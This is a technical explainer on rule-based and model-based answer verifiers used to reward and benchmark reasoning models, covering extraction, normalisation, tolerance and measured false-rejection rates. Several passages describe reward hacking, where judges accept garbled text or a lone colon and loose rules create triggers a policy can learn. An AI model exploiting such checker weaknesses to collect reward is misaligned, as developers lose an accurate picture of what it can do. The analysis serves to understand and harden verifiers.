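# Rule-based and model-based verifiers for language-model reasoning: wrongly rejected answers and exploitable judges

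## What an answer verifier does, and the two ways it can be wrong

An answer verifier is a program or language model that compares a response with a reference answer and marks the response correct (1) or incorrect (0). The reference answer is stored with the question and is assumed to be correct. Developers use verifiers for questions with short, definite answers, mostly in mathematics and science. They use the verdicts to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, and to calculate the benchmark scores used to compare these models.

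A verifier can reject a correct answer because the answer has an unexpected form, or it can accept a wrong one. Verifiers made of hand-written rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Verifiers that are language models accept more correct answers but are easier to fool, and a model in training can learn to fool them.

### From question to verdict

A competition problem from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model of that name, will do as an example. Positive real numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ add up to 17, and $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of

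$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}.$$

For exactly one positive integer $n$, $S_n$ is also an integer. The task is to find that $n$.

The model receives the problem as its prompt and reasons for several pages, with false starts and double-checks. It finds that the minimum is $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. If this equals an integer $m$, then $(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$, and since 289 is $17^2$, only the factors 1 and 289 work. That gives $n^2=144$, so $n=12$. The last line of the response puts the 12 in a box with a typesetting command. A verifier finds the box, extracts "12", compares it with the reference answer, also 12, and returns 1.

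Nothing before the box affects the verdict, so a response that reached 12 through a faulty argument would also earn a 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that this is an error if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, but not if only the final answer matters.

Integer answers are easy to check because there are few ways to write a number like 12. The mathematics questions in DeepSeek's training set also have expressions and equations as answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives $y=2x+1$ as an example. The equation $2x-y+1=0$ describes the same line but is a different string of characters.

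The verdict is then used in one of two ways. On a benchmark, the score is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, climbed from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and those percentages were averages of verdicts. In training, the verdict is the reward, and the model changes to get more of it. One checker can serve both purposes. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into a useful one, applied the same answer-checking logic to MATH, a set of competition problems, for both the training reward and the benchmark score. Because models often ignored the requested output format, the checker looked for the answer in three places instead of one. This sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, with no change in the models.

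### How a verdict becomes a lesson

*Tulu 3* also named the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score any response. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier and keeps the rest of the training setup. The model in training, called the policy, writes responses to questions with known answers. The verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the training algorithm makes the accepted responses more probable.

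How much more probable is the business of the algorithm. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts (16 in the training of DeepSeek-R1), and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

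The result $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. The update makes the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a single correct-or-incorrect judgment of the final answer affects the update for all the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning is pages long.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and the verifier marks all 16 properly. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the verifier instead rejects one of the four correct rollouts, perhaps because the model wrote a fraction where the reference answer has a decimal, that rollout's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.48, and the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

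If all 16 rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The question contributes nothing to the update, whether the policy solved it every time or never. Such groups are common. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, filters them out and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In one run that *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes, this filter removed 60.7% of the groups.

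Verifier errors can move a question into or out of this dead zone. If only one rollout in 16 is correct and the verifier rejects it, the model learns nothing from the question. If all 16 are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87. This is the largest advantage possible in a group of 16, because the formula gives an accepted rollout a larger advantage when fewer rollouts are accepted.

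### Rules and models

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written steps to extract an answer, put it in a standard form and compare it with the reference. The simplest comparison checks whether two strings are identical, so it fails to match "1/2" with "0.5", as Gupta and Joshi note. Converting both to numbers fixes this. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, can also test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. DeepSeek used it to filter mathematical solutions for its training data.

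Other cases depend on the question or on knowledge of the world. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of both kinds of verifier in mathematics, gives two examples: 90° and $0.5\pi$, which are the same angle in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A programmer can write a rule for either, but new cases will come up that the existing rules don't cover.

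A model-based verifier uses a language model to compare the answer with the reference. A typical prompt, which DeepSeek wrote for its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, contains the question, the reference answer and the answer under evaluation, with an instruction to write an analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect". Verifiers that write out their reasoning like this are called generative, and those that output only the verdict are called discriminative. Neither kind needs a hand-written rule for converting minutes to hours, because a capable language model has learned the conversion in training.

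But the model also reads the response it is evaluating, and that response can sway the verdict without containing an answer. Huang and colleagues found that inserting empty characters or garbled text easily fooled all the generative verifiers they probed. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. A rule-based verifier finds no answer to extract from an empty response and returns 0.

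These are only tendencies, since model-based verifiers also reject correct answers and rule-based ones sometimes accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of one rule-based checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

### Counting the two errors

A verifier can reject a correct answer, which is called a false rejection or false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is called a false acceptance or false positive. The example below uses a verifier that grades 1,000 responses, 600 of which are correct. The counts are invented but close to the averages that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based verifiers.

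| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 516 | 84 | 600 |
| Answer is wrong | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 516 out of 600, or 86%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 84 out of 600, or 14%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 4 out of 400, or 1%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 516 out of 520, or a little over 99%.

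Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false acceptances, but on hard questions precision can fall while the false-positive rate stays the same. If the same verifier, which accepts 86% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, checks 1,000 responses of which only 100 are correct, it accepts 86 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. Its precision drops to about 91%, although the verifier is no worse than before. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of correct answers in the test set.

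In the table, the verifier's errors lower the benchmark score from its true value of 60% to 52%. A second verifier that accepted 560 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones would report exactly 60%, despite giving 80 wrong verdicts. This might be tolerable for a benchmark, since the errors cancel in the total, but they cancel less neatly in training because the algorithm acts on each verdict separately.

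These rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which affect correct answers (or wrong ones) regardless of what they look like, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature such as a format or a keyword. A feature that makes the verifier err is called a trigger. Unlike a random error, a trigger is something a policy can learn to produce, and if the policy gains reward that way instead of by solving the task, it is reward hacking. So a verifier with a low false-positive rate on a fixed set of responses can still be exploited if its few errors have a trigger that the policy can learn.

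### Why the first open reasoning models used rules

When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it gave reward hacking as its reason for using only rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. One reward was for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, was for keeping to the required layout. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that they avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale RL". They add that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline.

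DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, where no rule can decide whether an answer is helpful. Guo and colleagues used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because they had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking.

A reward model in this sense differs somewhat from a model-based verifier. It typically scores a response without a reference answer, and a judge that has the right answer has an easier job. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using such a judge elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3, with the reference answer in its prompt, helped select correct solutions for a later round of supervised training, in which a model learns by imitating examples. But that judge was a one-off filter. In reinforcement learning, the verifier scores the policy's responses thousands of times and training updates the policy after each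 score, which creates far more opportunity for the policy to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. DeepSeek's observation about reward models was a sensible reason to be cautious about judges with reference answers, but it did not settle how they would behave as a training reward.

Other developers also favored rule-based verifiers. *DAPO* cites the hacking of reward models as its reason for using a rule. *Tulu 3* reports better results on grade-school arithmetic problems from the verifier's verdicts alone than from verdicts combined with a reward model's scores.

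This led to the belief that verifiable rewards were safe from gaming. Gupta and Joshi describe them as "widely assumed to be difficult to game", and cite one paper that calls exact matching unhackable and a survey that presents RLVR as having nearly eliminated reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the "absence of reward model error" as RLVR's key advantage, because a deterministic verifier computes the reward. It acknowledges one failure mode, in which an incorrect solution passes the check.

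That account leaves out false rejections. A deterministic program gives the same verdict every time, even when the verdict is wrong, so a rule that can't match 180 minutes with 3 hours will penalise the same correct answer throughout training. The account also doesn't cover language models used as verifiers, which developers turn to once they find out how many correct answers their rules reject. Anyone building or choosing a verifier therefore needs to know which answers each kind gets wrong and how those errors affect a training run or a benchmark score.

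## Writing a rule-based verifier: extract, normalise, compare

A rule-based verifier can make mistakes at any of its three steps: extraction, normalisation and comparison. Suppose the reference answer to a question is 1/3, and four responses give the final answers 12/36, 0.333, "x = 1/3" and "1/3." with a full stop. A human marker would probably accept the first, third and fourth, and would check the question before deciding about 0.333. Commonly used verifiers give different results for 12/36 and for the answer with the full stop.

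Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers. The one in verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, mostly matches strings. The Qwen-Math verifier and Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* first convert LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write formulas, into mathematical expressions. Huang and colleagues describe these two as roughly on a par.

Developers copy much of this code from one another. According to verl's documentation page *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, the framework's scoring of MATH answers follows an older evaluation library. inclusionAI's training system AReaL contains a copy of the Qwen-Math grader, and the opening comment in that copy lists code from Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek among its sources. A fault in one grader may well appear in several others.

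### Extraction

To make the final answer easy to extract, developers usually tell the model to put it in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box. The verifier finds the end of the box by counting braces, adding one at each opening brace and subtracting one at each closing brace. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{3}}`, the count runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the box ends where it returns to 0. Stopping at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1`. If the response hits its length limit inside the box, the count never returns to 0 and the verifier has nothing to compare.

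Models sometimes box intermediate results, so a response may contain several boxes, and the last is the natural one to extract. The MemGen project's copy of the verl-style scorer, *math_utils.py*, takes the first box instead, and the line that took the last is commented out.

The prompt also has to ask for the answer in the format the extractor looks for. By default, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), an adaptation of verl's scorer for DAPO, looks for "Answer:" and takes the rest of that line, so a response with the right answer in a box but no "Answer:" scores 0. The code searches only the last 300 characters of the response. According to a comment, this is enough because the longest answer in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters.

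An extractor that recognises only one answer layout rejects correct answers in any other, so many extractors have fallbacks. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the Qwen-Math code, looks first for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and otherwise takes the last number in the text. A scorer in XTuner, another training library, also takes the last number for grade-school arithmetic problems.

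The last number in a response may not be its answer. Suppose the reference is 3 and a response ends "so the probability is 1/3". The pattern reads 1 and 3 as separate numbers, so the verifier takes the 3 and accepts a wrong answer. If a response breaks off in the middle of a calculation, the verifier judges whatever number came last. Small whole numbers are common both as reference answers and in working, so the verifier will reward some of these responses by accident. The fallback also rejects correct answers, for example when a correct 12 comes before "as shown in step 3".

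ModelScope's function applies the same extraction to the reference answer. If a dataset stores the reference as 1/3 without a box, the function extracts only the 3. It then accepts a boxed 3 and rejects a boxed 1/3.

A verifier can avoid guessing which text is the answer by requiring an unmistakable marker. In verl's scorer for grade-school problems, the answer must follow four hash signs. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, which rewards the policy for learning the format before it can solve the problems.

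Math-Verify is more flexible. It tries a list of patterns, from the most specific to the most general, starting with the last match in the text for each pattern, and returns the first match it can convert into an expression. This lets it find answers in unusual places, but if it can't parse the real final answer, it may grade an earlier expression instead. Users can choose between two extraction settings or combine them. The LaTeX setting finds formulas only inside LaTeX delimiters such as dollar signs or a box, so it extracts nothing from a bare "x = 1". The plain-expression setting finds text like "1/2". The library uses both by default, and Hugging Face recommends keeping both on for responses and giving boxes first priority.

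Multiple-choice letters need their own extractor. Hugging Face advises against mixing it with the others because it will often pick up a stray A, B, C or D from the text. The Qwen-Math grader has a related fault because it converts the whole extracted answer to capitals before searching for a letter. The article in "it is a triangle" becomes an A, so the answer passes if the reference is A.

### Normalisation

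Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the meaning. The rules in *math_utils.py* are typical. They replace `\dfrac` and `\tfrac` with `\frac`, since these commands differ only in the size of the fraction on the page. They add missing braces to shorthand such as `\frac12` and `\sqrt3`, and turn 1/3 into `\frac{1}{3}`. They delete spaces, line breaks, degree signs, and LaTeX dollar and percent signs. If at most two characters come before an equals sign, the code drops them along with the sign, so "x = 1/3" becomes 1/3. One rule converts 0.5 to a half, but no rule converts 0.25.

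NVIDIA's code has no rule for converting slashes. If the reference is 1/3, it rejects `\frac{1}{3}`.

It is tempting to answer each false rejection with another deletion. But a deletion can make different answers identical, as these cases from the published code show:

| Rule | Intended effect | Unintended effect | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unit names | "3 hours" matches 3 | "3 minutes" matches "3 hours" | NVIDIA |
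| Delete commas from numbers | 1,000 matches 1000 | 12 matches the pair of solutions "1, 2" | NVIDIA |
| Keep only what follows the last equals sign | "x = 1/3" matches 1/3 | x + y = 0 matches 2x − y + 1 = 0 | NVIDIA |
| Delete single letters that stand for units | "5 m" matches 5 | 1 matches t + 1 | ModelScope |
| Allow a factor of 100, in case of percentages | 10 matches 0.1 | 1200 matches 12 | inclusionAI |

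The third row uses the line $2x-y+1=0$ from the previous section. NVIDIA's code reduces any equation that ends in "= 0" to 0, so it treats all such equations as the same answer. This can't happen on DAPO's training set, which has only whole-number answers, but the verifier can accept a wrong equation when someone reuses it on a broader dataset.

The fourth row comes from a list of units that includes t, m, g, h and other single letters. The code deletes a listed letter wherever no other letter, digit or underscore is next to it. That turns t + 1 into +1, which the comparison step treats as the number 1.

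Commas are hard to handle because they separate groups of digits in a number as well as items in a list. *math_utils.py* has no comma rule and rejects 1,000 when the reference is 1000. ModelScope's code strips a pair of outer parentheses and later ignores commas in numbers, so the point (1,2) matches 12. A safer rule would delete a comma only when groups of exactly three digits follow it.

Implementations also handle percent signs differently. Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1. *math_utils.py* deletes the sign, leaving 10, which does not match a reference of 0.1. The Qwen-Math grader accepts either value, with the drawback shown in the table's last row.

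Normalisation can be stricter in training than on a benchmark. When computing rewards, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX and several other corrections, so that the model has to produce a fully valid answer. This makes some sense, since the model can learn to write fractions properly. That reason doesn't apply to a benchmark, which should be this strict only if layout is part of what it tests.

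### Comparison

The comparison step should begin with the fastest test, which checks whether the two normalised strings are identical. If they are, the verifier returns 1 and stops. *math_utils.py* and NVIDIA's code have no further tests, which makes them fast and easy to debug.

The next test converts both answers to numbers. Computers store most decimals approximately, and models round their results, so the verifier needs a tolerance. The Qwen-Math grader treats $a$ and $b$ as equal if

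$$|a-b|\le 10^{-4}\max(|a|,|b|).$$

For $a=1/3$ and $b=0.333$, the relative difference is exactly 0.001, ten times the limit, so the verifier rejects the answer. It accepts 0.33333. For 0.3333, the relative difference equals the limit, so floating-point rounding determines whether the verifier accepts it.

Other projects use different defaults. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents an evaluator with a default relative tolerance of $10^{-9}$, which is 100,000 times tighter. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, rounds to six decimal places by default, so 1/3 becomes 0.333333 and doesn't match 0.333. Rounding to three places would accept 0.333, but it would also loosen the comparison for every other question in the dataset. A loose relative tolerance can also cause the off-by-one errors mentioned earlier.

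The symbolic test takes the most computation. The verifier parses both answers into SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other, and simplifies the difference. If the result is 0, the answers are equal. pita's *Math Grader* documents this procedure. The test can match equal answers written in different forms. For example, a commented-out test in the Qwen-Math grader compares $\sec^2 y$ with $\tan^2 y+1$, whose difference simplifies to 0.

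Simplification can take a very long time, according to the documentation of symeval, another evaluation library, so the verifier should run it in a separate process that it can kill. The Qwen-Math grader has an optional limit of one second, and CAMEL-AI's wrapper allows 30 seconds. When the Qwen-Math grader's symbolic comparison runs out of time, it returns false, so a correct answer that is slow to check gets a 0. Whether an answer is accepted may therefore depend on how busy the machine is.

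Parsing can fail as well. The Qwen-Math grader tries up to three parsers and, if none works, falls back on the raw string, which will rarely match. Similarly, if normalisation raises an error, *math_utils.py* compares the two unnormalised strings without printing a warning. Recording these failures separately from real rejections helps when debugging a verifier, because the two problems need different repairs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) separates them in its audit of four rule-based verifiers.

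The verifier from PRIME, an open reinforcement-learning project, combines two graders of this kind: a SymPy checker that OpenAI released with its PRM800K dataset, and the comparison function from the Qwen-Math models.

#### Sets, intervals, tuples and equations

Answers with several parts need rules for comparing the parts. For tuples and intervals, the Qwen-Math grader splits both answers at the commas and compares the parts in order. This is right for coordinates, but it wrongly rejects a list of solutions given in a different order, such as (2,1) instead of (1,2). The grader also removes the brackets without checking their type, so it matches the open interval (1,2) with the closed interval [1,2], although only the closed interval contains its endpoints.

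Math-Verify has separate types for these objects. It can work out that $\{1,3\}\cup\{2,4\}$ equals $\{1,2,3,4\}$, and it compares intervals by their endpoints.

The Qwen-Math grader compares equations by moving all terms to one side. It turns $y=2x+1$ into $y-2x-1$, and $2x-y+1=0$ into $2x-y+1$. These expressions differ only in sign, which the code allows, so it accepts the two equations as equivalent. But it rejects $4x-2y+2=0$, which describes the same line, because it doesn't test for other constant factors. Testing whether one expression is a constant multiple of the other would fix this.

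Math-Verify deliberately treats the reference and the response differently. It accepts the interval (1,2) as a response when the reference is the inequality $1<x<2$, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face's reason is that a model told to solve an inequality could otherwise copy it from the question and collect the reward. Similarly, the response $a+2z=2z+a=101$ is accepted if the reference is 101, but a bare 101 is rejected if the reference is the whole chain of equations. So a programmer who swaps the two arguments will get wrong verdicts without any error message.

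### The four responses

The table shows the results for the four responses when each answer is in a box and the reference is 1/3. The Qwen-Math column combines ModelScope's normaliser with inclusionAI's copy of the grader.

| Response | String matching (*math_utils.py*) | Qwen-Math line | Math-Verify, LaTeX setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/36 | Rejects: different string | Accepts: symbolic comparison | Accepts: symbolic comparison |
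| 0.333 | Rejects: different string | Rejects: outside tolerance | Rejects: differs at six decimals |
| x = 1/3 | Accepts: normalisation drops "x =" | Accepts: normalisation drops "x =" | Accepts: parser takes the value |
| 1/3. | Rejects: full stop remains | Accepts: normalisation drops the full stop | Rejects: full stop remains |

The full stop matters only if it is inside the box, because extraction discards the text outside it. NVIDIA's code instead takes the rest of the line. It accepts "1/3." if the model put dollar signs around the formula and rejects it otherwise.

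The Math-Verify entry for the full stop comes from Xin's audit, in which both settings of the library rejected `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop. This is surprising because Hugging Face's documentation lists dots among the minor formatting problems that the parser fixes. Removing trailing punctuation before calling the library takes one line of code.

Xin also tested the string normaliser from DeepSeekMath's code. It removes the full stop but rejects unreduced fractions such as 12/36, because it never does the division. Math-Verify's plain-expression setting rejected every unreduced fraction in the audit and even failed to match `\dfrac{1}{2}` with `\frac{1}{2}`. Xin does not count rejecting unreduced fractions as a defect, since that setting is not advertised as handling them. Still, others need to know the version and settings to reproduce a score reported "with Math-Verify".

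### Why no set of rules is complete

More complicated answers cause new failures. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, and found SymPy-based checking fragile on it. In one of their examples, the reference is `-4n\mathrm{i}`, with the imaginary unit in upright type, and the model's answer is `-4in`. They attribute the failure to both the reversed order of the symbols and the different notation for i. The order is unlikely to be a cause, since SymPy treats ordinary products as equal in either order. The LaTeX conversion probably produced two different symbols for i.

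In another example, the reference begins with the words "The generating function is" and gives a fraction times the product of $1/(1-t^n)$ over all $n\ge 1$. The model gave the same fraction and product, but it called the index $m$ and wrote the range as running from 1 to infinity. To match them, a verifier must delete the introductory words, recognise both ways of writing an infinite product, and ignore the name of the index. Huang and colleagues give a case that needs another rule, in which the reference is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 things from $n$, and the response is $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$.

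Equality checking also has a mathematical limit. Richardson (1968) proved in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all real $x$. The class consists of expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the variable $x$, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition (putting one function inside another), and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, so no algorithm can decide equality for the whole class either.

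Even without the absolute value, no algorithm can decide for every function $f$ in the class whether $f(x)\ge 0$ for all $x$. Once the absolute value is allowed, no algorithm can always recognise zero either. This is because $f$ is never negative exactly when $|f(x)|-f(x)$ is zero everywhere, so a program that always recognised zero could be used to decide whether $f(x)\ge 0$ for all $x$.

The theorem rules out a perfect checker for the whole class, however much work goes into the rules, but it does not explain most false rejections. Equality of polynomials with rational coefficients, for instance, is easy to decide by expanding both and comparing the coefficients. None of the failures in the table of four responses involves an undecidable problem.

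A negative result from SymPy may therefore mean either that the expressions differ or that SymPy failed to simplify them. Isaac Physics' *Marking Maths, Part 2*, an account of marking students' answers by computer, describes a partial remedy, which is to evaluate both expressions at random points and check whether the values agree within a very small error. Agreement doesn't prove equality, so Isaac Physics uses the test to flag possible matches for a human to review. Human review isn't available during a training run, but a verifier can still use the test to find candidates for a slower check.

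Some equivalences depend on the question, so a function that receives only the two answers can't judge them. In another case from Huang and colleagues, the question asks for an acute angle, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°. A verifier that deletes the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785. Converting every 45 to π/4 would be wrong for any question that isn't about angles. An answer of 0.333 is correct if the question asks for three decimal places and wrong if it asks for an exact value. If a question asks a student to factorise an expression, the original expression is algebraically equal to the right answer but isn't in the required form. Isaac Physics added a separate check of the expression's form for such questions.

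## Measuring how many correct answers the rules reject

No set of rules is complete, so every rule-based verifier rejects some correct answers. Its own output doesn't show how many, because a rejected correct answer gets the same 0 as a wrong one. To tell them apart, researchers have had the responses judged again by more reliable methods, using strong language models and human markers. One audit needed no judge because it constructed answers that had to be correct. The published figures range from about 5% to 70%, partly because the verifiers and questions differ and partly because the percentages are not all shares of the same total.

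### Labelling a sample of responses

The most direct method is to collect responses, have a trusted judge label each one, and count how many of the correct ones the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of the mathematics datasets MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1, and collected 8,000 responses from four models. Two of the models write short solutions. The other two reason at length and are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response after seeing the question, the reference answer and the answer extracted from the response.

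To check the labels, two people independently marked 1,000 examples, including 200 from a fifth dataset of general-science questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was lowest, at 0.91, on Skywork-OR1 and the science questions.

The table gives the recall of the three verifiers on responses from the larger of the two long-reasoning models.

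| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Precision was about 99% or higher for all three on mathematics, and 98% or higher on science.

Huang and colleagues' headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the string-matching verifier. The other two, Qwen-Math and Math-Verify, reject 7% or 8% of correct answers instead of 14%, so their extra parsing and symbolic comparison recover roughly half of the correct answers that string matching rejects. They help much less on general science, which includes physics and finance, and where the best of the three verifiers still rejects 42% of correct answers. Math-Verify also has much lower recall than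 Qwen-Math on general science, although the two are nearly equal on mathematics. A verifier's recall on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on another.

Recall also fell as the responding model got stronger. Math-Verify averaged 92% on the two long-reasoning models and did better on the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. This is plausible, since a weak model's correct answers will mostly be to easy questions. But the models may also differ in how they write their answers, which could lower recall even on the same questions. Comparing the models only on questions that all of them solved would separate the two causes. Either way, recall measured at the start of a training run may overstate recall at the end.

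Someone repeating this measurement has to decide how many responses to label. Only the correct ones count towards recall. With $n$ independent correct responses, the 95% margin of error on a recall $R$ is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}},$$

so pinning down a recall of 93% to within two points takes about 625 correct responses, or just over 1,000 responses if 60% are correct. Several rollouts for one question are not independent, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures within groups of eight rollouts. Under the usual correction for clustered samples, eight such rollouts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones ($8/(1+7\times0.53)$). It is much better to label one response to each of many questions.

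Labelling errors distort the measured false-negative rate more when the verifier has high recall. Suppose a verifier accepts 570 of 600 correct answers, a recall of 95%, and rejects all 400 wrong ones. If the labeller marks 8 of the wrong answers as correct, the verifier appears to have accepted 570 of 608, and its measured false-negative rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. If its recall were 35%, the same 8 errors would raise the rate only from 65% to about 65.5%.

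False acceptances are so rare that a sample may contain none even when the true rate is above zero. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a strict symbolic checker with a language-model judge on 400 responses and reports no false acceptances. When an event never occurs in $n$ trials, the rule of three, a standard approximation, puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at $3/n$, which is 0.75% for 400 responses. But the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, so if half of the 400 responses were correct, $n$ would be 200 and the limit would be 1.5%.

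### Re-examining the rejections

If nearly everything a verifier accepts is correct, re-examining only the rejections saves labelling effort. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale for the PRIME project's verifier in *TinyV*. They had the smaller of the two DeepSeek models from the previous study answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. They then kept the responses that contained a boxed answer and that the PRIME verifier had rejected, which left 226,000 responses to 95,000 problems.

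Two language models then judged every rejection: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which answered directly, and Grok-3-mini, which reasoned first. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a false rejection only if both models judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the 226,000 rejections (38.5%) were wrong, affecting 40,000 problems. For problems from one source, CN_K12, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

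Xu and colleagues also reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one answer, which left out part of the solution. This shows that the models seldom marked a wrong answer correct, but not how many correct answers remain among the other 139,000 rejections, which at least one model marked wrong. Because an answer counted only if both models marked it correct, 87,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

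The measured rate of false rejections, however, depends heavily on what counts as correct. Xu and colleagues' examples of false rejections include 85.71 for a reference answer of 600/7 and 1.3% for a reference answer of 1.27%. A strict marker would reject both unless the question allowed rounding.

Grok-3-mini also sorted the affected problems by cause. The most common was natural language in the reference or the response. For example, one reference is "Any odd number of participants" and the response is "odd". Another reference is the bare list 16, 3, 1, 1, and the response gives the same numbers as values of $w$, $d$, $a$ and $b$. Formatting came second, as when the response is 18.8 and the reference is 18.8°. Differences in notation were third, as when the reference is the interval $(-\infty,-5)$ and the response is $k<-5$, or when the reference is $1\pm\sqrt{19}$ and the response lists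 the two solutions separately. With enough effort, a programmer could write rules for most of the formatting and notation cases. The language cases are much harder because the same answer can be worded in so many ways.

The same method gives a more extreme result on physics. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of textbook and olympiad problems, uses a rule-based verifier with separate rules for nine types of answer. Answers the rules reject go to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 6,720 responses to parts of olympiad problems, the rules accepted 739. The language model judged 1,753 (29.3%) of the other 5,981 correct.

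That is a smaller share than the 38.5% in *TinyV*, but the verifier is far worse. If the language model's judgments are right, 2,492 of the responses were correct and the rules accepted only 739 of them, a recall of less than 30%. The rules did well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and the correct answers they rejected were mainly equations, intervals, numbers, tuples and short phrases.

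Chen and colleagues treat the language model's verdicts as correct, although its instructions are fairly lenient, with a tolerance of about 2% for estimates. But even if a quarter of the answers that the model accepted and the rules rejected were wrong, the rules' recall would rise only to 36%.

### How a 14% error rate can make 36% of rejections wrong

The 14% from Huang and colleagues is a share of correct answers, while the 38.5% from *TinyV* is a share of rejections. The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly describes its figure as a share of "model-generated responses", which would include accepted ones. Xin mentions reported "false-negative rates near 38%", which is probably the same figure, also mislabeled.

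Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 800 are correct. The verifier rejects all 200 wrong responses and 14% of the correct ones, or 112. So 112 of its 312 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes.

In general, let $p$ be the share of responses that are correct and $f$ the false-negative rate. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the share of its rejections that are mistaken is

$$w=\frac{pf}{pf+(1-p)}.$$

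With $f$ fixed at 14%, $w$ depends entirely on how often the model is right:

| Correct responses ($p$) | Mistaken share of rejections ($w$) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 73% |

If most of a verifier's rejections are mistakes, the questions may simply be easy for the model. The share of rejections that are mistakes will also rise during successful training, even if the rules get no worse, because the model gives fewer wrong answers to reject.

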